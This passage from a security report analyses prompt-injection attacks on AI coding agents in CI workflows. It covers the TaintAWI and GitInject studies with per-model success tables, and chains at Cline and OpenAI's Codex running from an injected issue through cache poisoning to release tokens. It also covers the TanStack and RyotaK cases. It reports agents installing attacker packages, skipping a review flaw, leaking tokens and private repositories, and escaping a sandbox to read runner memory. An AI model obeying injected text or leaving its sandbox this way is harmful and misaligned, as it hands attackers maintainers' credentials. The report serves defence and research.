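The two actions with a check do much better, which suggests that defaults matter. Similarly, of 881 workflows in which outside text could reach something dangerous, 335 had an effective check supplied by the action, while only 56 had one that the workflow's author had added.

But the table probably makes the Claude action look safer than it is. TaintAWI follows text that the workflow file puts into the prompt, and would miss text that the agent fetches itself, which Daelman found dangerous too. It also does not check for instruction files in a pull request. The survey leaves out the growing number of workflows that start an agent without a ready-made action.

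The 3.7% could also overstate the real danger. "Exploitable" here means that the researchers could trace an open path, not that they attacked the repository and stole something. Some of the workflows may never run successfully, and in many the attacker would gain little more than the power to label or edit issues. Nearly four-fifths of the confirmed cases used AI Inference, so the survey covers careless use of model output more than full coding agents. It is good evidence that hundreds of public workflows had this flaw, but it does not reliably show what fraction of coding agents an outsider could use to steal credentials.

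The researchers prioritized 187 of the unknown cases. They could report only 85 privately, because the other 102 repositories offered no private channel. Maintainers replied to 26 reports, and in 24 of those cases they accepted or fixed the problem.

### What GitInject found with live agents

Isbarov and colleagues attacked real workflows to see what the agents did. Their tool, GitInject, creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow, opens a hostile issue or pull request and waits for GitHub to run the job. It then checks the repository for evidence that the attack worked, such as a token in a comment, and deletes everything. Attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw leave no such evidence, so a model judged those reviews and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

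Researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, running each attack five times per model. At least one serious attack succeeded against every provider's agent. The table counts the successful credential, reconnaissance and review attacks against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It excludes the attack that uses an oversized pull request to run up a bill.

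| Model | Through issue or pull-request text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

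Six of the nine models followed no instructions that arrived as issue or pull-request text, but seven followed instructions in an instruction file. To check that the route made the difference, the researchers gave the same instructions to the same models both ways. In fourteen comparisons across the seven models that followed the file, the instruction worked only from the file in ten and by either route in four.

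One of the two file attacks stole a credential. The other got a flaw past Claude's review without stealing anything or running commands. Its pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in a way that could reveal them through tiny differences in timing. The same pull request included an instruction file with the claim that another team reviewed such comparisons. Claude relied on this claim and passed over the flaw, though it had caught the flaw when the file was absent. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the credential thefts in the same study but does nothing against this attack.

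Outsiders could still instruct the agent through issues in Cline's workflow, which responded to any comment that mentioned the agent. The agent running on GPT-4o mini posted a list of the repository owner's private repositories in all five runs. Claude and Gemini refused the same request.

The Claude and Codex review workflows ran under `pull_request`, so with GitHub's default settings for that trigger, they would have no model key when reviewing an outsider's change to a public project. The danger is greater for projects that get around this by sending secrets to forks or by switching to `pull_request_target`, as the researchers did for Gemini.

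### Other platforms, simulators and small samples

On GitLab, the review attack on Claude Code, like the token theft, worked only from an instruction file. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, both attacks worked from a file in all five runs. The token theft also worked from the pull request's description in all five runs, and the review attack did in one. The researchers wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate outsiders' text from the owner's configuration, but they did not examine it closely enough to be sure. They did not test GitLab's own AI agent, Duo.

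AgentDojo, one of the simulators that missed attacks on real credentials, also predicted success for eight attacks that a real runner blocked. The other two simulators matched the live results more often (79.7% of the time, against 73.9% for AgentDojo), but only because most of the attacks failed and these simulators predicted failure every time.

A platform's rules can block an attack that the agent would otherwise carry out. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest ideas, and one that they discarded was to hide an instruction in the error message of a failing test, where an agent that repairs builds would read it. When the attack came from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five attempts. When it came from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a detail that the workflow checks for.

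Five runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals allow for a success rate as high as 43% for an attack that failed all five times, and as low as 57% for one that worked all five times. This uncertainty favours the attacker, who can try again by opening another pull request. If an instruction worked one time in ten and attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

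To check whether their results depended on exact wording, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten rephrased versions of each of two attacks, by each route. All twenty instructions in files worked, and all twenty in pull-request text failed. This suggests that the difference between the routes is real for this model, though a patient attacker would try more than rewording.

### Will better models solve this?

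Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks that had fooled older models from the same companies, and no model newer than Gemini 3 Flash followed an instruction in issue or pull-request text. If this trend continued, outsiders would find agents steadily harder to steer.

Google's results fit the trend less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, obeyed both instruction files every time. All three companies have since released newer models, so GitInject does not show how well current ones resist. It also used only two file attacks per model, too few to establish a reliable resistance rate for the models it tested.

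A more basic difficulty lies in the harness, the part of the agent that assembles the model's prompt and runs its tools. The harness loads an outsider's instruction file and presents it as the owner's. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the model then cannot tell an outsider's instructions from the owner's. Their own results suggest this is slightly too strong, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did refuse, perhaps because they recognised that the requests were suspicious whoever had made them. Recognising suspicious requests would help against a request to publish a token, but less against a plausible project rule, such as an instruction to skip a folder that really does belong to another team. A model that rejected every such rule would be of little use to the owners who write them.

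The harness could instead load instruction files only from the project's own branch. Maintainers who try to do this by blocking particular filenames have to keep updating their list as the set of trusted files changes. During the study, Isbarov and colleagues saw that set grow from Markdown documents to include custom commands and tools in other formats. They did not test whether attackers could use the new formats.

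A better model would not fix the Prompt-to-Script flaws either. The script in GitHub's old template treated the model's answer as safe, so even an ordinary summary could have broken the shell command if it contained an apostrophe.

Model resistance is still useful because it stops many attacks that would have worked in 2025. But two tests of Claude with the same open setting gave very different results. In Daelman's experience, Aikido could almost always extract a token, while Isbarov and colleagues, attacking through issue text in GitInject, failed in every run with three Claude models using Anthropic's example triage workflow. The models, instructions and surrounding workflows may all have differed, and a maintainer can't know which test the next attack will resemble.

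### Product flaw or user's mistake?

The vendors have mostly treated these attacks as a known limit of their products that users must guard against through configuration. Anthropic rated Guan's finding 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and blocked the one command Guan had used to list processes. It said the security-review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation now advises using the action only on trusted pull requests and requiring approval for outside contributors.

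Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan showed that the agent was meant to prevent such leaks, citing its code, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation.

Guan thinks these fixes don't address the cause. He told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had added warnings to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. He argued that the attack on Anthropic's action should still work with different wording, though he had not tried to bypass the fix. He also objected that none of the three companies had published an advisory or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. He told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of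 the problem.

The vendors have a fair point about some cases, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's main actions block outsiders by default, and a maintainer who sets the list of permitted users to an asterisk has turned off a documented protection. Wiz considers leaving this check to the workflow's author a design choice, not a bug, but says the author may not understand the risk.

That defence is weaker where the vendor wrote the configuration. OpenAI's labelling workflow and the Anthropic triage example that GitInject tested were both open to any user. Google's example triage workflow let an instruction in one issue change the labels on another, and Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had copied it or a close variant before Google corrected it. GitHub published the template with the unsafe shell command. In the Copilot case, the user only assigned an issue that looked harmless.

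So far, formal responsibility has tended to fall on the projects. After Wang and colleagues reported their findings, two projects that used Claude Code Action in their workflows, the medical-imaging tool nnUNet and the model-training tool XTuner, fixed those workflows and received CVE numbers for the flaws.

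## From a minor job to the release job

An outsider who controls a job that sorts or labels issues can also take over the release job if the release job runs a file that the labelling job can change. This is possible because the jobs in a project share storage, code and accounts. The labelling job itself usually holds few valuable credentials. It may have only a model API key and a token that can edit issues, so a maintainer might reasonably expect a successful prompt injection there to do little harm.

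### What jobs share

GitHub Actions keeps a cache for each repository so that jobs don't have to download the same dependencies every time. A job saves a folder under a name, called a key, and later jobs use that key to restore the folder. In cache poisoning, an attacker saves altered files under a key that a more privileged job will use. That job then unpacks the files and may run them with its permissions and secrets.

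Houwing credits the security researcher Adnan Khan with showing in 2024 that an attacker can use a job with no secrets and a read-only token to poison the cache, and through it reach release workflows. The token's limits applied to the repository's code and issues, but not to the cache. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes an example in Angular, a widely used framework for web applications. An outsider could run commands in one of Angular's workflows by giving a branch a crafted name. Khan recognized that the cache made this dangerous, even though the workflow had only a read-only token and used no secrets.

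That research involved no AI agent, and neither did the real attack on Ultralytics in December 2024. The Ultralytics attackers also got in through a branch name. Houwing writes that the project's release workflow restored the poisoned cache before building the first two malicious releases. The attackers who compromised the TanStack JavaScript packages also used a cache.

Jobs also pass each other build artifacts, files such as compiled programs that one job uploads and another downloads. If the release job publishes a program that an earlier job compiled, whoever controls the earlier job decides what the project ships. Artifacts can also leak credentials. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found tokens in the build artifacts of projects owned by Google, Microsoft and AWS.

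Jobs share the repository, so one whose token can push commits can change the code that the release job will build. Many projects require an approving review before a change goes in, but the reviewer doesn't have to be a person. GitHub originally let workflows approve pull requests, and their approvals counted. According to Houwing, GitHub added a setting in 2022 to prevent this but still allowed workflow approvals by default, to avoid breaking existing workflows.

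Finally, several jobs or projects may depend on one account. Houwing traces the March 2025 attack on `tj-actions/changed-files`, which used no AI agent, to the compromise of another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`. That compromise most likely exposed the personal access token of the bot account that maintained the `tj-actions` project.

### Drawing the paths

These connections are easy to overlook because they often don't appear in any one workflow file. A maintainer can find them by drawing the project as a set of points joined by arrows. The points are the text that outsiders can write, the jobs, the stores that jobs share, the credentials, and the actions that a credential allows, such as publishing a release. An arrow runs from one point to another if an attacker who controlled the first could then obtain or control the second. Three relations cover most cases:

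- **Can read.** An arrow runs from a job to every credential that code in the job could obtain, including those in the runner's memory or in leftover files.
- **Can alter what the other runs.** An arrow runs from an issue's text to the agent that reads it, from a job to a cache it can write to, and from that cache to any job that restores files from it.
- **Can be exchanged for.** An arrow runs from a credential to whatever its holder can get with it. An identity token, for example, may be exchangeable for the right to publish a package.

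A release credential is at risk if the arrows lead to it from outsiders' text, in any number of steps. Searching backwards from the credential is usually quicker, because a project has few of them. The maintainer lists the jobs that can read the credential, then everything those jobs run, then everyone and everything that can change what they run. The drawing should show everything the platform permits, even if the workflow's author never intended it. It should include the arrow from an issue to the agent even if the model usually refuses injected instructions, because some may still succeed.

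TaintAWI, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, automates a narrower search of this kind. It turns a workflow file into a directed graph. The points are pieces of data, such as an issue's title, and the steps that use them. The arrows show the order in which steps run and where the data goes. The scanner discards a path if the workflow's conditions would stop an outsider from starting the run. The researchers do not count a warning in the prompt as a barrier, because the warning is part of the same natural-language text that the attacker is trying to override.

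TaintAWI does not cover cache poisoning, artifact poisoning or sandbox escapes. It can therefore show that an outsider might control a labelling job, but not that they could then reach a release by poisoning the cache.

### The path through Cline's repository

Cline is a coding agent that developers run in their editor or from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow itself had limited access. Its repository token could read the code and write to issues, and the only stored secret it used directly was an Anthropic API key.

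Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described a path from this job to Cline's production releases:

outsider's issue → triage job → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing tokens → production release

The first arrow existed because the workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository with his own API key. His title presented installing a package as a routine step before triage, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt. The package's install script then ran without Claude having read it. In the GitInject experiments, three other Claude models refused every instruction in an issue or pull request. An attack may be harder for a model to recognise when it resembles ordinary housekeeping.

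The triage job could alter the cache because it ran on the repository's default branch and so shared a cache with the nightly release. Its workflow file did not mention caching, but at that time any workflow could write to the cache. GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job's token could not delete one. However, GitHub removes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. Since November 20, 2025, it has done this immediately instead of once a day, so an attacker could fill the cache to push out the genuine entries and then save altered ones under the same keys in a single run.

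The nightly job restored its dependencies from that cache at about 2 a.m. UTC. The job held publishing tokens for the VS Code Marketplace, Open VSX (another registry of editor extensions) and npm.

Cline's credentials for publishing nightly versions, which are unfinished builds for people willing to test them, were equivalent to its production credentials. Khan explains that both extension registries issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

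Cline's production release workflow was better protected. It did not restore files from the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. Neither protection would have stopped someone who stole the nightly tokens from publishing directly to the registries.

### The unauthorised release of February 17

Khan reported the flaw privately through GitHub on January 1, 2026, and emailed Cline's security address the same day. He wrote to a developer on January 8, messaged the chief executive on January 18 and emailed again on February 7. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on February 9, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials.

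Cline replaced both extension tokens, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked the deletion on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page omitted the exposed one.

A further warning came on February 10, when an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and Open VSX. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which answered the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

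At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an attacker used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release 14 minutes later, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). But the version stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean one and revoked the right token.

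The attacker had added a single instruction that installed another open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The Cline program itself was identical to the previous version. Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate and says it poses no security risk, and the GitHub advisory rates the incident as low severity. But Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, points out in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that OpenClaw can run commands, read files and browse the web. An attacker able to send it instructions would not need to install any malware. Snyk does not suggest that anyone used OpenClaw this way.

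The damage could have been much worse. A thief who took all three tokens from the nightly job before February 9 could have sent malicious code to users of Cline's editor extension, which could update automatically. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, while the command-line program had around 90,000 downloads a week. Cline audited its releases from December 21 to February 17 and found no unauthorised version apart from 2.3.0.

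### What nobody has established about the theft

Cline has confirmed that the triage workflow was open to prompt injection, that it shared a cache with the nightly release, and that the unauthorised release used a publishing token Cline had failed to revoke. Its post-mortem explains how an attacker could have got from the workflow to the token, but does not trace how the actual attacker did so.

Khan concluded from indirect evidence that someone had poisoned Cline's cache, perhaps with Cacheract, an open-source tool he had written to demonstrate cache poisoning. Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly runs failed in an unusual way when the cleanup step of GitHub's checkout action stopped without printing anything. Cacheract alters that step, and a faulty alteration causes this kind of failure. Khan called the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether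 the intruder had started there. After the February release, he stressed that he had tested only on his copy and had not attacked Cline's repository.

The evidence does not show whether the same person caused the failed runs, wrote the anonymous email and published version 2.3.0. The email's author also claimed to have a valid Open VSX token, but Cline says it had replaced that token the day before. Khan presumes the February attacker exploited the flaw he had reported. Snyk states this as fact, while the AI Incident Database qualifies it with "reportedly".

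Khan's presumption is reasonable. The workflow had been open to any GitHub user for seven weeks, the failures fit cache poisoning, and the nightly job held the token that was stolen. But tokens can leak in other ways, and neither Khan's account nor Cline's includes a log that connects an injected issue to this theft. The Cline case is therefore strong evidence that an AI agent made a project's releases vulnerable, and somewhat weaker evidence that an attacker used the agent to reach them.

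### The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository

The issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository was also open to any GitHub user. Wang and colleagues used a simplified version of it as their main example in May 2026. They traced an outsider's influence only as far as the agent and the labels, and assumed that the attacker stayed inside the agent's sandbox.

In November, two researchers at the security company Depi extended the path to OpenAI's npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe a chain with more stages than the one at Cline:

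outsider's issue → labelling agent → tokens in the runner's memory → shared cache → build job → identity token → npm release

Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox did not hold the AI agent"), describes how an injected issue got Codex to run commands in a sandbox that restricted its access to the network, files and other processes. The sandbox had left open a debugging channel in a shared temporary folder, which the researchers used to reach the runner program's memory. There they found the repository token and a second token for the services that support a running job, neither of which was in the agent's own environment. With this access, an attacker could prepare a poisoned cache entry for a more privileged build job, whose tests would run the planted file.

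In the last stage, the attacker would create a fake Codex release and rely on a maintainer to delete it, unknowingly triggering a workflow the attacker had prepared. That workflow could obtain an identity token and exchange it for the right to publish the package. OpenAI used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts an identity token from an approved pipeline instead of a stored publishing token, so the attacker would not need to find a long-lived npm credential.

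According to Antipov, Depi demonstrated the command execution and token theft in its own test environment, and did not confirm that it could release a malicious version. Depi also tested the sandbox escape in a mode that let the agent write to its working folder, while OpenAI's public workflow used the stricter read-only mode. The full chain remains unproven against OpenAI's actual settings, so the evidence does not fully support Worty and Madder's claim that they could "gain control over the publishing pipeline" of the real package.

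The cache stage is also uncertain because, on June 26, 2026, GitHub restricted cache writing by jobs that outsiders can start. The two researchers say they started working together about six months before they published, so they may have begun before that change. If they tested the cache stage after it, the attack would have depended on the particular workflow's permissions.

Depi reported the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports. Antipov wrote on November 15 that OpenAI had fixed the workflow, without giving the date of the fix. The workflow now sends the issue to a model that has no tools for running commands. An outsider may still be able to make the model apply a wrong label, but can no longer reach the runner's memory through it. OpenAI paid an initial $1,000 and was still considering the final amount. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the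 official package.

### Which arrow each remedy removes

Breaking one arrow stops an attack if every path to the credential passes through it. Khan recommended the first three remedies below, and Cline adopted the fourth after learning that its credential revocation had failed.

| Remedy | Arrow it removes | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No shell or file-editing tools for the agent that sorts issues | From an outsider's issue to commands on the triage runner | Influence labels and comments |
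| No caches in jobs that hold release credentials | From the shared cache to the release job | Alter artifacts, dependencies or source code that the release job uses |
| Separate package names and publishing accounts for nightly versions | From the nightly tokens to a production release | Publish a malicious nightly version to the people who test it |
| Revocation tested against the token itself | From a leaked token to a release | Use the token until someone learns of the leak |

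The order of events at Cline shows why the last remedy matters. On February 9 Cline removed the triage workflow and stopped using caches in its publishing workflows. These changes blocked further thefts by that route, but if the thief already had the npm token by then, as the anonymous email suggests, only revoking the token could help. Cline now verifies revocation by checking that the old credential no longer works or by comparing its fingerprint with that of the credential it meant to revoke, rather than relying on a management page.

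Khan advises removing the file-editing tools along with the shell. Even without a shell, an agent that can edit files may get code to run by editing a script that a later step in the same job runs. Tools that only read files cannot poison a cache, though they can expose credentials, as Microsoft showed with Claude Code's file-reading tool. Cline removed its triage agents and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell.

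Release jobs take somewhat longer without a cache because they have to download their dependencies again. Khan thinks integrity is worth a few extra minutes in a release build. The agent's own job can keep using a cache, because the danger comes from the release job restoring files that other jobs have saved.

Publishing nightly packages under separate names and from separate accounts would have confined the Cline thief to a package that few people install. A new name alone would not have been enough, because a nightly extension published under the old identity would still have used a token that covered the production extension. Cline did not list this separation among its remedies, but it stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions, with a signed record of the source commit and workflow run.

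npm now offers another way to separate a stolen token from a release. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can submit a new version but not publish it, so a maintainer has to approve the version with a second factor. The separation is incomplete. A stage-only token can still deprecate versions and move the tags that tell npm which existing version to install, so a thief might be able to direct users back to an old release with a known flaw.

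GitHub has also blocked one route from a minor job to the release job for many projects, without waiting for their maintainers to act. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the change, dated June 26. If a job runs in the default branch's context and someone other than a collaborator can trigger its event, it can read that branch's cache but not write to it. Cline's triage job, which ran whenever a stranger opened an issue, would now fall under this rule. If such a job tries to save files to the cache, it gets a warning and continues.

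The rule depends on the event that starts the job, not on who wrote the text the job reads. Jobs that start on a schedule or after a push keep their write access. An agent that triages new issues every night therefore keeps it even though strangers wrote much of what the agent reads, and could still poison the cache. Scheduled agents were common in the GH-AWTrace logs. Since September, maintainers have been able to close this gap with the `cache-mode` setting. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes it as a response to the technique behind recent compromises. According to GitHub, the setting controls cache access for a whole workflow or a single job, so a maintainer can restrict the nightly agent without slowing the project's other builds.

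## Deployment keys, publishing tokens and short-lived identity tokens

The attacker who published the unauthorised version of Cline used an npm token that still worked eight days after Cline began replacing its credentials. Anyone with a copy of a stored token like this can use it from any machine until it expires or somebody revokes it. Cline has since moved to trusted publishing, in which the pipeline proves its identity to the registry at each release and the project stores no publishing token.

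Registries have also shortened the lifetime of the tokens that people still store. GitHub, which owns npm, has abolished npm's long-lived "classic" tokens. According to *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*, developers now have to regenerate their tokens at least every 90 days. However, a thief would have enough time to use a stolen token even if it were valid for only a few days.

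### How a job exchanges an identity token for access

Suppose a job has to deploy a web service to Amazon's cloud, AWS. If the team stored a deployment key, GitHub would give the job a copy, and AWS would accept that key from anyone who presented it. With an identity token, the job gets access in four steps. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* describes the first two in detail.

1. The workflow's author gives the job a permission called `id-token: write`. Despite its name, this permission gives no write access to anything else. The job receives two environment variables, which hold the address of GitHub's token service and a credential for making requests to it.
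2. The job asks for an identity token and names the service it wants to use. GitHub returns a signed statement that gives the repository, the branch or tag, the workflow file, the event that started the run, the deployment environment (if the job uses one) and an expiry time.
3. The job presents this token to AWS, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the contents with a policy the team wrote in advance.
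4. If they match, AWS opens a temporary session with the role that the policy protects.

Package registries work the same way, except that they issue a temporary upload token in the last step. On PyPI, that token lasts at most 15 minutes, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*.

### A loose policy and a tight one

Most cloud policies test the token's "subject", a line of text that GitHub builds from the repository's name and one other detail. That detail is the deployment environment's name if the job uses one. Otherwise it is usually the branch or tag, or a note that a pull request started the run. The table shows four policies for an imaginary repository, from loosest to tightest.

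| Subject that the policy accepts | Jobs that can open the cloud session |
|---|---|
| Any (the policy doesn't test it) | Jobs in any repository on GitHub, including an attacker's own |
| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*` | Jobs in this repository, on any branch and in any environment |
| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch that use no environment |
| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:environment:Production` | Jobs that use the Production environment, after any approval it requires |

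According to trackr.live's *The Missing sub Condition*, AWS has refused to create new policies of the first kind since early 2026 but did not change existing ones. Teams that adopted identity tokens early should therefore check their old roles.

GitHub's *Configuring OpenID Connect in Amazon Web Services* gives examples of the second and third kinds. The asterisk is convenient because it lets one role serve both test deployments and releases, but it also lets anyone who can push a branch add a workflow there that deploys to production. The software company Classmethod attributes many of these wildcards to a limit in AWS. A policy could test the subject only once, and the subject contains either a branch or an environment, never both, so teams that wanted to require both often used a wildcard that accepted any branch or environment.

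A coding agent makes the third policy riskier because a job that starts when someone opens an issue runs on the default branch, usually `main`. A triage agent's job would therefore satisfy the policy if it had permission to request an identity token, and the standard workflow for Anthropic's Claude Code Action includes that permission. The fourth policy excludes the agent's job as long as only the deployment job uses the Production environment. Under this policy, the token's subject omits the branch, so the team also has to restrict the environment to the main branch in GitHub's settings.

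Even a strict policy could admit the wrong repository if it relied on names, because someone could register an abandoned organisation name, recreate the old repository and obtain tokens with the same subject. GitHub (2026) adds permanent ID numbers to the subject for repositories created after July 15, 2026. Older repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

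### Trusted publishing on npm and PyPI

npm has offered trusted publishing to everyone since July 2025, when GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced it. A maintainer who uses GitHub Actions records the repository's owner and name, the filename of the release workflow and, optionally, an environment.

npm has no field for the branch. Someone who can push a branch could put an altered workflow on it under the trusted filename and publish from there. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends filling in the optional environment field and allowing only the main branch to use that environment.

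npm also goes on accepting stored tokens after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing. To end this, the maintainer has to choose a separate setting that disallows tokens. Until then, a forgotten token is as dangerous as it was at Ultralytics or Cline.

A package registry may be unable to distinguish an agent's job from the release job when both are defined in the same file. PyPI warns that GitLab's identity tokens identify the top-level pipeline file but not the job. npm's check on GitHub has a similar limit, because jobs in the same workflow file share a filename. An agent should therefore run from a different workflow file than the release, or at least outside the release environment.

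### Any program in the job can make the same request

GitHub's signed statement identifies only the job as a whole, so neither GitHub nor the registry can tell from it whether the official upload tool or an installation script requested the token. Any program that can read the two request variables can request its own token, and a program with enough access to the runner's memory can take one from there.

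As with the repository token, a short lifetime limits later reuse of an identity token but doesn't stop an attacker from using it immediately. PyPI therefore advises maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens" and to let only code they would trust with a stored token trigger one. The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed that npm's workflow credentials can be extracted, although npm's documentation describes them as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused".

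### How attackers published 84 malicious TanStack versions

No AI agent was the entry point for the TanStack attack of May 11, 2026. The malicious commit carried the author name "claude", but Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), written for TanStack that day, describes that identity as fabricated.

The attacker first opened a pull request from a fork. A TanStack workflow running under `pull_request_target` built each pull request to measure how it changed package sizes. The workflow's author knew that building strangers' code there was dangerous and had given the job a read-only token. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that this restriction did not affect the shared cache. At 11:29 UTC, the job saved a poisoned dependency cache under the key that the release workflow would later look for. Two minutes later, the attacker made the pull request identical to the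 main branch, so that it showed no changes, and closed it.

The attack had no visible effect for almost eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned files, and the attacker's code ran while the job was still testing. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malware used an identity token from the runner's memory to upload packages directly to npm.

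The first packages appeared eight seconds before that run ended. A second merge had already started another run, which published a second set. Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages without stealing an npm token or altering the publishing workflow. SafeDep says the attacker published with a stolen GitHub token, but Linsley and NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attribute the releases to the identity token.

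An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of them itself, because npm does not let a project unpublish a version that other packages depend on. The malware looked for cloud, GitHub, npm and SSH credentials on each machine that installed it, then tried to publish itself in other packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. OpenAI was among the companies exposed. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports an intrusion limited to the company's GitHub environment. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) gives the malware a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

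Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

GitHub's June 2026 restrictions on checkouts and cache writing made the start of this attack much harder. But malicious code that enters a release job another way, such as through a compromised dependency, can still take the identity token the way the TanStack attack did.

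### What TanStack's provenance attestations proved

The malicious packages had valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source and the pipeline run that produced a package. npm creates these attestations automatically when a public project releases a public package through trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab.

Projects do not need to keep a signing key for this. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of release evidence in package registries, explains that the signature relies on a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore ties the certificate to the job's identity token, and the certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. An attacker who holds the identity token can therefore obtain both a genuine signature and permission to publish.

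The TanStack attestations were entirely accurate, since the packages did come from a run of TanStack's release workflow, on its main branch and on a machine hosted by GitHub. But the attestations did not show that the workflow's own publishing step had uploaded the packages, or that they contained only code the maintainers had approved. A user who checked for the expected repository and workflow would have accepted the packages.

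npm's attestations reach Build Level 2 of SLSA, a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) corrects several reports that described the attestations as meeting Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot poison another's cache and that the build cannot reach the key that signs its record. TanStack's pipeline met neither of these additional requirements, and *Mini Shai-Hulud* concludes that a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack.

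A project on GitHub can reach Level 3 by building through a shared workflow written by someone else, but it then has to trust whoever controls that workflow. Even a perfectly isolated build will package malicious code that is already in the source or its dependencies.

An attestation still helps against a thief who publishes from their own computer with a stolen token, because the thief cannot produce one that names the project's pipeline. But people who install the package have to notice that the attestation is missing.

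SLSA also notes that both TanStack runs had ended in failure, a signal that ordinary verification tools ignore. An alert for any package published by a failed run would have caught this attack within minutes, but it would miss an attack whose malware didn't break the tests. A more general check is to have someone else build the package from the same source on separate machines and compare the results, since a clean rebuild would not have matched the poisoned packages.

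### RyotaK's flaw in Claude Code Action

Anthropic's Claude Code Action uses the same kind of exchange to get access to GitHub. By default, it sends the job's identity token to an Anthropic server, which returns a token for the Claude GitHub App. The second token gives write access to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

RyotaK (2026) of GMO Flatt Security showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* how an outsider could obtain it by steering the agent. The action's check for write access let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]", apparently because the developers assumed that a repository's administrators install the bots that act on it. But anyone can register a GitHub App and use it to open an issue in a public repository. Wiz's similar attack needed a maintainer to have allowed all bots, whereas this one worked with the default setting. The action also checked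 that the account was human when someone summoned Claude by mentioning it, but not when a workflow ran Claude with a fixed prompt.

In the demonstration, the issue's description imitated an error message, and Claude tried to recover by running commands from the description. Claude then wrote the contents of its environment into the issue, including the two variables for requesting an identity token. With those, an attacker could repeat the exchange with Anthropic's server and get write access to the repository.

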